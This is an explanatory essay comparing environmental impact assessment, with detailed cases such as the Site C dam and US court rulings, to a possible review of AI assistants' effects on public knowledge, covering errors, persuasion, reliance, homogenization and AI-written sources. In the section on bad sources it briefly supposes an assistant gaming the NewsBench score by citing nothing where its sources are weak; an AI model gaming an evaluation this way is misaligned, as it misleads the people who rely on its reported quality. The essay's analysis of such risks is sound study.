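# Environmental impact assessment as a model for reviewing AI assistants' effects on public knowledge

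## How does environmental impact assessment work?

Environmental impact assessment is the study of a project's likely effects on the environment before the project is approved, and the law usually requires it. Specialists forecast how a dam, a motorway or a mine would affect the rivers, animals and people around it, the public comments on the forecast, and officials then decide whether the project may go ahead. The practice began in the United States in 1970, and most governments have since adopted some version of it. Because it examines harm in advance, it is an obvious model to consider for reviewing how AI assistants affect what the public knows. (An AI assistant is a system that uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary language, either as a chatbot or inside a search page.) Whether the method would work for AI assistants depends on how assessors carry it out in practice.

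### Origin and spread

In February 1969 Senator Henry Jackson introduced a bill to fund environmental research and set up a council to advise the president. He cited the Santa Barbara oil spill, which had caused an outcry but had not led to a comprehensive programme. His bill had no rule about individual projects. Lynton Caldwell, an Indiana University professor who was advising Jackson's committee, proposed one. In April he told the senators that "we cannot afford to continue to learn from experience" and that a statement of desirable outcomes would achieve little without an "action-forcing" device, which would require any agency that proposed something to evaluate the environmental effects in the proposal itself.

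Hardly anyone noticed the clause. According to *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, the Federal Highway Administration's history of the Act, debate centred on the new council, and nobody in the White House understood how much the clause would matter. President Nixon signed the bill on New Year's Day 1970, a slow day for news.

*The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (1970) required federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement had to cover the expected impact, unavoidable harm, alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the action would permanently use up. Agencies also had to consult other bodies with relevant expertise and make the statement public. The Act also covers many private projects, because granting a permit can count as a federal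 action.

Environmental impact assessment spread quickly to other countries. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) put the number that practised it at more than 100. By 2012, 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations either had a national law on it or had signed an international agreement that dealt with it, according to *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022). Cashmore and colleagues also note that the method grew out of political pressure, and that practice came before theory. Scholars still disagree about its purpose. Some think it should give decision-makers accurate forecasts, while others think that when it works, it does so by slowly changing what officials and developers care about.

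### The steps, on the Peace River

Site C is a hydroelectric dam on the Peace River in northeastern British Columbia, with a reservoir 83 kilometres long. Its proponent (the company or public body that wants to carry out a project) was BC Hydro, a provincially owned electricity utility. The federal and provincial governments appointed a three-person panel to examine the plan, and its long public record shows how the steps of an assessment fit together (Joint Review Panel, 2014).

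Screening is the decision whether a project needs an assessment. For Site C that was easy, and the province had announced a review before BC Hydro submitted its project description in May 2011. Smaller proposals have to be sorted, and Emerson and colleagues describe three tracks in the US procedure as it stood before the most recent changes to the law. An agency can exempt a proposal that belongs to a category with effects known to be minimal. If the agency is unsure, it writes a short assessment, which may end the process with a finding of no significant impact. Proposals that could do significant harm require a full environmental impact statement.

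The next step is scoping, which settles the effects, places, periods and alternatives that the assessment will examine. For Site C, written guidelines set the scope after consultation with the public and with First Nations and Métis groups. Following those guidelines, BC Hydro chose valued components, which are the parts of the environment that people consider worth protecting and that an assessment concentrates on. They included fish, wildlife and heritage sites. Each component had its own maps, which showed a local area where the dam itself might harm the component and a larger regional area that included other projects whose effects might combine with the dam's.

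Assessors measure a project's effect on a component against a baseline, which is the component's existing state and trend. For the Site C dam, BC Hydro described the Peace River Valley in three situations: as it stood in September 2012, in future with other foreseeable developments but without the dam, and in future with both. Comparing the last two shows the dam's own effect. The starting date matters a good deal because a 2012 baseline treats past losses as normal. Earlier dams had already flooded up to 70 percent of the valley, and Site C would flood about half of what remained.

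Specialists then predict the project's effects. At Site C, their predictions ranged from ice on the river to noise near the construction site. The panel expected significant harm to fish, some birds and bats, and rare plants, but no measurable effect on a large river delta downstream. Reservoirs can raise the level of methylmercury, a toxic compound, in fish. The panel acknowledged that it was unsure how this would affect people who ate the fish, and wanted more analysis. US regulators once required agencies to describe the worst case when they faced such gaps in knowledge. They dropped that rule in 1986, after critics pointed out that anyone can imagine a worse case by adding one more variable, and required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence instead.

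Assessors have to judge the significance of the predicted effects, meaning whether each one is serious enough to matter for the minister's decision. BC Hydro rated each remaining effect on its direction, size, geographic extent, duration, frequency, reversibility and probability, on the existing state of the affected area, and on how confident the scientists were. Much of this is judgement, and the result depends on whose loss the assessor counts and over how large an area. Site C, for example, would end farming on the valley's bottom lands. The panel called that loss insignificant for agriculture in British Columbia but, in the same sentence, very serious for the farmers who bore it.

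In principle, an assessment examines alternatives in the same way as the project. BC Hydro compared Site C with single dams further upstream and with chains of two, three, four and seven smaller dams, and found that the small differences in benefit did not justify the extra cost. But it had defined the study's goal as developing the hydroelectric potential of one stretch of river, so every option involved dams. The panel also pointed to geothermal power and energy saving, and noted that the province's energy policy had ruled out some options before the assessment began.

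Mitigation means reducing the harm. Assessors prefer to avoid it, then to minimise it, then to restore what the project has damaged, and finally to compensate for the rest. As an example of avoidance, BC Hydro dropped its plan to take rock from a site called Tea Creek after a preliminary study found bats living in the outcrop, and chose an existing quarry elsewhere. But the panel concluded that nothing could mitigate the harm to First Nations' fishing, hunting and trapping.

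Public comment happens throughout the process but is most visible near the end. BC Hydro's impact statement was more than 18,000 pages long. After reading it and sending BC Hydro three rounds of questions, the panel held 26 days of hearings in communities near the dam, according to CNW's *Joint Review Panel for Site C project issues report* (2014). In the United States, the agency publishes a draft statement, collects comments and answers them in the final version.

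The panel set out the dam's benefits and harms and left the decision to the elected federal and provincial governments. BC Hydro's *Environmental Programs* records that both approved the dam in October 2014. According to the federal Minister of the Environment's *Decision Statement*, the minister found that the dam was likely to cause significant adverse environmental effects, and the federal cabinet then decided that those effects were "justified in the circumstances".

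Follow-up is monitoring after approval to compare what happened with what assessors predicted. The minister made follow-up a binding condition. BC Hydro must check the forecasts of downstream water flow, water level and ice against measurements every year for the first 20 years of operation. It must also track methylmercury in fish until the levels stabilise, and publish annual reports.

### Who does what

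The proponent usually pays for the study, and in Canada it also writes it, which gives it considerable influence over the evidence used to judge its project. Under the US Act, a federal agency is responsible for the statement, even when a private company wants the permit. The authority sets the guidelines, checks the work and makes the decision. At Site C these roles were not fully separate, because one of the two governments that approved the dam also owned the company that proposed it.

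Members of the public supply local knowledge and objections, and they can go to court. Two First Nations with hunting, trapping and fishing rights under a treaty of 1899 sued over the Site C dam, arguing that the cabinet could not approve it without first deciding whether it infringed those rights. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Prophet River First Nation v. Attorney General of Canada* (2017). Judges in such a case decide whether the cabinet's decision was reasonable and within the limits of the statute, not whether the dam was a good idea. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

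### What the law demands

In most systems, environmental impact assessment is a duty to study and disclose a project's effects, rather than a test that the project can fail. The U.S. Supreme Court made this clear in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had agreed to a ski resort on an undeveloped mountain in Washington State, and opponents said that it should first have produced a full plan to protect the local mule deer. A court of appeals agreed with them, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the agency had properly examined the harm, the Act would have allowed it to approve the resort even if the entire herd would be lost.

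Critics have reason to call this duty weak. The justices said it does two useful things: it makes officials consider the harm before they commit themselves, and it gives the same information to everyone else, including other public bodies with the power to act on it. Hard limits come from other laws, such as the US statute that stops federal agencies from putting endangered species at risk. Cashmore and colleagues find that procedural assessment of this kind dominates worldwide, partly because countries have found it hard to agree on substantive goals and write them into law. If the method were copied for AI without such limits, a company could still release a feature after a published review found that it would damage public knowledge.

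The project assessment described so far is also limited in scale, because it examines one proposal at a time. A strategic assessment examines a whole policy, plan, region or sector. A 2001 European Union directive requires it for certain public plans and programmes, because earlier EU law covered individual projects only after governments had settled the larger questions. US law leaves a similar gap. In an example from teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a company rolls out a 5G mobile network. The Act may apply to some of the antennas, but nobody has to study the network as a whole.

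### From rivers to public knowledge

Public knowledge here means what people in a society know or can readily find out, together with the shared sources they rely on. It includes both the fact that a reservoir is unsafe to fish in and the health agency's web page where residents can look that up. The information ecosystem behind it consists of the people, institutions and technologies that produce, check, pass on and use information, and that depend on one another. For example, a reporter covers a council meeting, a volunteer cites the article in an online encyclopedia, a search engine lists the article and the encyclopedia entry, and a voter reads one of them. If the reporter's paper closes, the encyclopedia has less to cite and the search engine has less to list.

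The comparison between AI assistants' effects on public knowledge and damage to a river valley rests on who bears the harm and how it builds up. Someone who gets a quick answer from an AI assistant may be happy with it, and so may the company. Any harm falls on third parties, such as the newspaper that paid for the reporting and lost a reader's visit, or the citizens who later have one newspaper fewer. A single lost visit is trivial, but any damage builds up over millions of them, and no single victim has lost enough to complain or sue. Pollution often causes harm in this way, and lawmakers turned to assessment in advance partly because waiting for a crisis had worked so badly. Some governments have already adapted environmental impact assessment to algorithms.

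The differences are just as clear. BC Hydro could map the places where the dam might harm fish, but information has no physical boundary, and a wrong answer in one country can turn up in another within hours. The Site C panel held hearings in the communities nearest the dam, whereas a search page has no nearest community. People also adapt to what they hear about an assistant. If they learn that it makes mistakes, they may start to check its answers, stop using it, or trust it anyway, while a forecast of ice on the Peace River doesn't change how the ice forms. People also disagree about what outcome they want. Experts may dispute how much mercury will end up in a fish, but nobody wants more of it, whereas what counts as a well-informed public is a political question. Environmental assessors face arguments over values too, as the farmland verdict shows, but they can usually start from a measurement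 that both sides accept.

A hypothetical company runs a search service with 40 million monthly users in five EU countries. In four months, it plans to start showing answers from a language model by default. In environmental assessment terms, the company is the proponent and the change of default is the project. An environmental assessor would first notice the short timetable. BC Hydro and the public authorities spent 26 months on the Site C impact statement before the panel began work, and the panel then had another 225 days.

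## Which effects of AI assistants on public knowledge might need assessing?

Assessors of dams know roughly what to look for because earlier dams have flooded valleys and put mercury into fish. AI assistants are too new to have a similar record, but researchers have started to list their possible effects. In their review *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) name three ways AI could make a whole society worse at working out what is true. AI can persuade or manipulate people. People can also let AI do thinking they used to do themselves, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. And AI output can flow back into the material that people and AI systems learn from, which narrows the range of ideas in circulation. Factual error isn't one of the three, but it belongs on an assessor's list too, and it is the easiest to test.

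All of these effects grow with use, and use has grown fast. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, a survey of nine countries, 38 percent of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week. The 2025 figure was 24 percent (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*).

### Wrong answers and bad sources

An assistant can get a fact wrong, rely on an outdated page or credit a claim to a newspaper that never printed it. The harm depends partly on whether the reader checks. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

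The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. The EBU and BBC reported at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while the other three assistants each had them in fewer than 25 percent. The EBU also reported major factual errors, such as invented details or outdated information, in one answer in five, and noted some improvement on an earlier BBC test.

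The EBU was still citing those figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer models had come out by then, and newer tests found higher accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots over 14 days with factual questions about fresh news from six regions. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1 percent were correct, and the best four chatbots each scored above 90 percent. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) checked news summaries from three web browsers with built-in AI and found that the original article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences. The rest were not all false, since some made claims that the article neither confirmed nor contradicted.

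The models improved between these tests, but the tests also measured different things. The broadcasters' journalists judged whole answers, including whether they credited sources properly. The chatbot test mostly measured whether facts were right. The browser test was even easier in one respect, because the software had access to the article. A language model also did most of the marking in that test. An assessor's choice of measure would therefore largely determine the verdict.

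Checking an assistant's facts is not enough. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Measures of sourcing have gaps too. *NewsBench* (2026) scores the sources an answer cites from 0 to 100, according to the type of source and whether a state controls it, but leaves out answers that cite nothing. An assistant could therefore raise its average by citing nothing in answers where its sources would be weak.

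Better accuracy may also lead people to check answers less. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* argues that people will trust a system that is 95 percent accurate in a way they wouldn't trust one that is 70 percent accurate. If readers stop checking, they could end up with more false beliefs even though the system makes fewer errors. The paper's test didn't measure readers' behaviour, so an assessor would need to find out whether this is true.

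### Persuasion

Persuasion has the best experimental evidence of the three mechanisms in the review by Yang and colleagues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the study, also co-wrote the review.

In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human who was trying to change their mind, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Relative to that group, randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the AI systems moved it 8.2 points more than they did. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters,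 including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues and to win. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI systems. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the same AI, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and to human typing speed, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were wrong. So an assistant that makes many claims quickly can be persuasive even when some of them are false, and users are unlikely to complain.

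When the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Hackenburg and colleagues write that because so little remains, the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

These experiments overstate how much a search page would persuade people. The researchers told the AI to persuade participants and paid them to keep talking to it. Someone who reads two sentences above a list of links gives the AI far less opportunity. But Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies that build assistants can decide which positions their models will and won't argue for, and that concern does apply to search. A company could tilt many answers slightly without telling a model to persuade anyone.

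### Reliance

A person who lets an assistant do the reasoning may get a better result now but be less able to do the work alone later. Sendfull's *Cognitive Offloading to AI* describes a randomised trial of nearly 1,000 high school students. One group practised with ordinary GPT-4, one with a version that gave hints and withheld solutions, and one without AI. Both AI groups did better during practice. After the researchers took the AI away, the students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did 17 percent worse than the group that had practised without AI. The students who had used the hint-giving version did not do worse than that group.

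*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reports on a study in which people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They put in less effort while practising, but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had used web search or had personal feedback from human editors. The paper also describes a memory experiment in which people who had worked on ideas partly with AI were worse, a week later, at remembering which ideas were their own and which came from the AI. This may matter more for public knowledge than the cover letter result, because people who can't remember where a belief came from can't easily reconsider it when the source turns out to be unreliable.

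There is much less evidence of lasting harm. Gerlich found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on tests of critical thinking, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). But this correlation can't show whether AI use weakens reasoning or weaker reasoners use more AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) argues that studies so far do not establish a decline that persists after people stop using AI. The school trial doesn't contradict this, because those students failed to learn something new rather than losing an ability they already had. Short experiments support the first step in Yang and colleagues' warning of cognitive decline, that people hand over their thinking to AI and that this can harm them, but the rest of the argument is inference.

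Reliance could also hurt people who never use an assistant. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises an argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. Someone deciding how to invest needs to know about their own circumstances and about stocks, bonds and the economy in general. People usually learn both at once, and what they learn about investments and the economy adds to shared knowledge that others draw on. If an assistant gives each person good advice, fewer people do that learning and the shared knowledge may stop growing. Every user could be satisfied while this happened, which is one reason user satisfaction is a poor measure of the effect.

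### Sameness

If a thousand people write wedding speeches with the same assistant, each speech may improve while the speeches become more alike. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), controlled studies have found that AI can raise the quality or novelty of one person's work while reducing the variety across people.

The measured effect is small so far. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a slight but statistically significant move towards sameness, which was stronger in tasks that restricted what people could suggest. Qiu and colleagues studied real-world use of GPT models and found that variety dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed down, though it rose in other periods. Yang and colleagues write that feedback between people and AI "already drives homogenization".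 That seems fair for writing and brainstorming, where the experiments have been done. These studies don't test the much larger claim that political opinions or beliefs about the world are also growing alike.

People also disagree about whether sameness is harmful. The browser study found that AI summaries reduced the political bias of the news they summarised. Some readers will see that as progress, while others will see a partisan newspaper that its readers chose deliberately losing its distinctive viewpoint.

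### AI output in the sources

Assistants depend on text that others wrote, and more and more of that text now comes from AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that AI wrote about 9 percent of newly published US news articles in whole or in part. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 100 articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. It found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong date, in 41 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second.

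Errors may also feed back into AI assistants. An assistant might cite an article with an invented quotation, a blogger might copy the quotation, and the next assistant would find two sources that seem to confirm each other. Later models may train on both. Researchers call the worst outcome of training on AI output model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy with each generation. Developers can guard against it by filtering AI-written text out of their training data and keeping older text. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points to the harder problem that filtering can't make people's own writing independent again once AI has influenced what they think and how they write.

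Each link in this loop is plausible, and the newspaper study gives good evidence for the first, but the loop as a whole is still theoretical. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models it mathematically and finds that the same feedback can improve both human and machine knowledge, make both worse or settle into a steady state, depending on how heavily people rely on AI. An assessor would need to measure that reliance to predict which outcome to expect. Yang and colleagues write only that feedback loops might also split the public into groups with separate beliefs.

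Assistants could also damage sources just by answering questions that would once have sent readers to news sites, Wikipedia or online forums. Şimşek points out in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI* that assistants would then be weakening the journalism they depend on.

### Benefits

An assessment would need to cover benefits as well as harms, just as an assessment of a dam would need to count its electricity. One benefit comes from AI assistants' ability to persuade, which also worries researchers. Conversations with AI can lead people to reject conspiracy theories, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such effects were still detectable after a month or two. They also cite an experiment in which AI led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Which effect occurs depends on what the company, or whoever writes the instructions, wants from the conversation.

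Assistants can also correct false beliefs without being asked. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The test was small, but search engines are the right comparison because the alternative to an AI answer is often a page of search results, which also contains falsehoods.

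Assistants may also make explanations much easier to get. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, which sells such systems, expect assistants to adapt lessons to each learner and give more people access to specialist knowledge. A patient can ask what a word in a hospital letter means, then ask for a simpler explanation, without feeling that they are wasting a doctor's time. These benefits are mostly forecasts, though the cover-letter experiment and the hint-giving tutor show that good design can help people learn or at least avoid the harms of reliance.

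The gain could be largest in languages with few sources. Someone whose language has a tiny encyclopedia and no science magazines could ask a question in it and get an answer that draws on English material. The EBU's test can't settle how well this works, because all 14 of its languages had a public broadcaster with a newsroom. However, *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) hypothesizes that an assistant also brings foreign assumptions with it, and that local ways of knowing come to feel less authoritative beside its answers. The paper notes that the studies of reliance behind this hypothesis took place in Western countries.

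### Why the effects are hard to assess

Environmental harms are hardest to assess when they are spread thinly over many victims, delayed, cumulative or disputed. AI assistants' effects on public knowledge have all four features to varying degrees, and different effects could be observed in different places.

| Effect | Where an assessor could see it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or badly sourced answers | In one conversation, if someone checks the facts and links | Diffuse: many small errors, scattered over millions of users |
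| Persuasion | In a comparison between people who did and didn't talk to the assistant | Cumulative: most of one conversation's effect fades, but repeated ones may add up |
| Reliance | In people who work without the assistant, weeks or years later | Delayed: the early results often look good |
| Sameness | Only across a population | Disputed: some people welcome less variety in news or opinion |
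| AI output in the sources | Only in the whole body of published text | Cumulative and delayed: each article adds a little |
| Better explanations and corrected beliefs | In one conversation; a better-informed public only in a population | Disputed: it depends on what people would otherwise have read |

Companies mostly test AI assistants one conversation at a time, so they can miss effects that appear only across a population. A reviewer can find a false date by reading one transcript, but can't detect sameness that way, since each speech in the wedding example is fine on its own. The reviewer might also spot a slanted argument, but measuring how much it persuaded anyone requires a control group.

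If each of the search company's 40 million monthly users in the hypothetical case reads just one AI answer a month, and one in 22 is wrong (the error rate for Gemini 3 Flash in the chatbot news test), users would read about 1.8 million wrong answers a month, nearly all too trivial for anyone to report. Persuasion is probably a smaller worry here than it would be for a chatbot, since few people will argue with a search page for 14 minutes. Sameness may be a larger worry, because people who type the same question would read much the same paragraph instead of picking from different links. Four months is long enough to test the accuracy of the answers and run a short randomised trial on what users believe after reading them, but too short to find out whether users in the five countries will reason less well in two years, or whether local newspapers will have begun to copy the answers.

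## How would an assessor decide what to examine?

An AI company may change its assistant many times a year, and nobody could study six kinds of effect in depth each time. Environmental assessors are also short of time, so they screen projects to decide which need an assessment, then scope each assessment to decide which effects to study. If either step wrongly excludes a harm, the scientists never study it.

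### Lists, thresholds and exemptions

The EU sorts projects mainly by type. *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011, amended in 2014) always requires an assessment for projects on a first list, such as airports and long-distance railway lines. For projects on a second list, each member state decides whether one is needed, either case by case or by setting thresholds. Ireland's Department of Housing explains that a state may set two thresholds. Below the lower one, a project needs neither an assessment nor an individual examination. At or above the higher one, it always needs an assessment. Officials examine projects in between individually, considering their nature, size and location. The developer (the directive's word for the proponent) supplies a description, and the authority normally has up to 90 days to decide. It must publish its main reasons either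 way.

EU countries may exempt a project from assessment if its only purpose is national defence or the response to a civil emergency. The US government has also been widening its exemptions for routine categories of action. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, encouraged agencies in April 2025 to set a dollar threshold below which projects would need no review. A year later it told them they could cite past reviews as evidence that a category is normally harmless. Under the older guidance, agencies first had to monitor whether the predictions in those reviews had come true. An AI regulator that copied the new approach could exempt "routine model updates" because nobody had predicted harm from earlier ones, even if nobody had checked whether they caused any.

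Thresholds are easy to apply, but size is only a rough guide to harm. According to the preamble to the EU directive, projects in sensitive places often have significant effects. For an AI assistant, the obvious measure of size is the number of users, which EU law already uses for online services. A user threshold would cover the invented search company, with its 40 million users. It could miss an assistant with 200,000 users in a language that has one newspaper and a tiny encyclopedia, even though that assistant might soon become the main source of written answers in the language. A regulator could cover both with a list that always includes AI answers shown by default on a general search service, plus a rule for languages with few sources. Even then, if the authority took its full 90 days, screening alone would use up three of the company's four months.

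### A grid with 8,800 boxes

Once a project needs an assessment, someone has to decide what it should cover. The 1970 US Act gave agencies little help with this, so four scientists, Leopold, Clarke and colleagues (1971), offered them a method in *A Procedure for Evaluating Environmental Impact*. They set out a large grid, now known as the Leopold matrix. It has 100 activities that a project might involve along the top, such as building highways and bridges, and 88 features of the environment down the side, such as erosion and aquatic life. Each of the 8,800 boxes is a possible effect, but in early trials only 25 to 50 applied to a typical project.

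The assessor first ticks the activities that matter, usually about a dozen, and draws a diagonal line through each box where one of them could have a significant effect. The most important boxes then get two scores from 1 to 10. Magnitude is the scale of the change, which the assessor should be able to estimate from facts. Importance is how much the change matters in this case, which is a value judgement. Leopold and colleagues give the example of bridges that cause a lot of riverbank erosion because the ground is loose. The erosion might score 6 or more for magnitude, but only 1 or 2 for importance if the river already carries plenty of silt without trouble.

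Keeping the scores separate lets a reader accept the facts and dispute the judgement. But the numbers are easy to misuse, because no two boxes in a grid share a scale. An 8 for erosion isn't twice a 4 for bird life, and a total of all the boxes would be meaningless. Leopold and colleagues recommend comparing a box only with the same box in a grid for another version of the project.

### Valued components

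Leopold and colleagues told assessors to write about the high-scoring boxes and leave out trivial side issues, but many did the opposite. For *An Ecological Framework for Environmental Impact Assessment in Canada* (1983), Beanlands and Duinker reviewed more than 30 Canadian impact statements and held ten workshops with about 150 officials, consultants, academics and company staff. They described a "shotgun" approach, in which assessors covered every element of the environment superficially, whether or not it was relevant to the decision. Few statements had a central question to guide the fieldwork, and predictions, if any, were usually vague.

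A minister who reads a survey like that learns how many species live in a valley, but not what a dam will do to any of them. The few teams that worked to a clear ecological plan finished within the usual period, so lack of time doesn't excuse the others.

Beanlands and Duinker's remedy was to begin with what people value, such as a fishery or an endangered species, and to study whatever connects the project to it. In social scoping, assessors find out what the public cares about. In ecological scoping, scientists ask whether the project could affect the valued component, directly or indirectly, and whether they can realistically study that effect on the component itself. If they can't, they look for something else to study. This happens often, because people tend to value species near the top of the food chain, while projects often disturb the bottom. Beanlands and Duinker advise assessors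 to predict the change in whatever is nearest to the valued component that they can study scientifically, and then to use professional judgement to estimate the effect on the component itself.

Assessors in Canada and elsewhere adopted the idea of valued components and widened it. The conference paper *Refining Environmental Impact Assessments* includes cultural, social and economic properties among these components, which makes the idea easier to apply to public knowledge.

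Local news reporting would make a good valued component for an AI review. Ordinary people can say why it matters, and an assessor can trace how AI answers might harm it. Readers might click on fewer links, so the newspaper would earn less and employ fewer reporters. Four months would be too short to observe a newsroom shrinking, but the search company could count clicks within days. The assessor would then have to judge how many lost clicks lead to the loss of a reporter's job, and should state that this is a judgement. "Public knowledge" as a whole would be a poor component, just as "the environment" would be, because almost anything affects it and no one could say what to measure.

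### A small grid for the invented case

Suppose an assessor has consulted the public and settled on three valued components for the invented search company. The scores below are also invented, only to show how the grid works. Each box gives magnitude first and importance second, and a dash means no significant direct effect.

| What the company would do | Local news reporting | Volunteer-written reference works | Accurate public beliefs about vaccines |
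|---|---|---|---|
| Show an AI answer above the links by default | 7 / 8 | 8 / 7 | 3 / 5 |
| Summarise current news stories | 6 / 8 | – | 2 / 6 |
| Answer health questions directly | – | 3 / 4 | 4 / 9 |
| Use English sources where local ones are scarce | 2 / 5 | 5 / 7 | 4 / 8 |

The assessor scores the effect of direct health answers on vaccine beliefs at only 4 for magnitude because assistants now get most factual questions right. The importance is 9 because a parent who believes a false answer may leave a child unprotected, and that child can infect others. Someone who trusts assistants less could change the magnitude score without changing the importance score.

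The grid can't show how one column affects another, such as the harm to reference works when local newspapers close. Leopold and colleagues told assessors to concentrate on first-order effects to avoid counting the same harm twice. That works well enough for a mine, but in an information ecosystem much of the harm may come through later links in the chain of effects. The assessor would therefore need a diagram of those links as well as the grid. A grid for one company also leaves out what rival search services are doing at the same time.

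### What counts as the project?

A dam is easy to identify as a project because it has a site, an owner and an opening date. The EU directive on environmental impact assessment defines a project as construction works, installations or schemes, or other interventions in natural surroundings, and a software release doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. An assessor reviewing an AI assistant could treat the language model, the product that uses it, a default setting in that product, or an update as the project.

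Assessing the model would let one review cover every product that runs on it, but the model's effects depend on where people use it. The same model might quiz a student in one product and replace a page of links in another. Assessing each product would account for these differences but could miss the biggest change. Suppose the search company had already offered AI answers for a year to anyone who pressed a button, and two million people did. Turning the answers on by default would need hardly any new code, yet it would put them in front of 40 million people, most of whom never asked for them.

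AI assistants are updated too often for a full assessment each time, but some updates matter, as when variety dropped suddenly after certain GPT releases. The EU is considering a rule for a similar problem with pipelines and industrial sites. According to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, a 2025 proposal would have authorities only screen changes to an existing project, and require a full assessment only for major works with risks at least similar to those of the original. An AI regulator could likewise run a short standard test on each new model version and ask for more if the results got worse. This would work only if someone had assessed the original launch, because the regulator would need those results for comparison.

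Proponents may also be tempted to cut a project into pieces, each too small to need a full assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, courts and the Council on Environmental Quality have long told agencies to avoid this "improper segmentation". The search company could turn on AI answers for 2 percent of users in one country, then for 10 percent, then in the next country, and call every step a minor experiment. Gradual launches are sensible because they expose mistakes while few people are affected, but the assessment should cover every stage of the planned launch. Here, that means AI answers by default for all 40 million users in all five countries, including the model and the page layout. Later changes of model should go back to screening.

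### How far to follow the consequences

Even a well-defined project has a long chain of consequences, and assessors have to stop tracing it somewhere. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (29 May 2025), the US Supreme Court gave agencies wide freedom to stop early.

The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway from the oil-rich Uinta Basin in Utah to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new lines, wrote an impact statement but did not study in detail the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. According to Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ*, the board had no authority over drilling or refining, thought the effects of future drilling speculative, and could not easily identify which refineries would take the oil. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. In 2023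 an appeals court largely agreed with them on the environmental review, noting that nobody disputed the railway's purpose of expanding oil production.

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that ruling, but for different reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency may draw a "manageable line" around the effects of the project under review. It need not study separate projects in other places or at other times, even if officials can foresee them and they would never happen without the first one. Courts must accept the agency's choice as long as it is reasonable. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three, reasoned that railways have to carry oil like any other freight, so the board couldn't have rejected the line because of what the oil would do and didn't need to study those effects.

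Paterson argues in *After Cumulative Effects* that if the ruling had come a decade sooner, it would have narrowed the review of the Keystone XL oil pipeline on its most contested subjects, including tar sands extraction and refining. Agencies won more than 80 percent of the time in the dozens of later rulings that the law firm WilmerHale reviewed in *One Year After Seven County* (2026).

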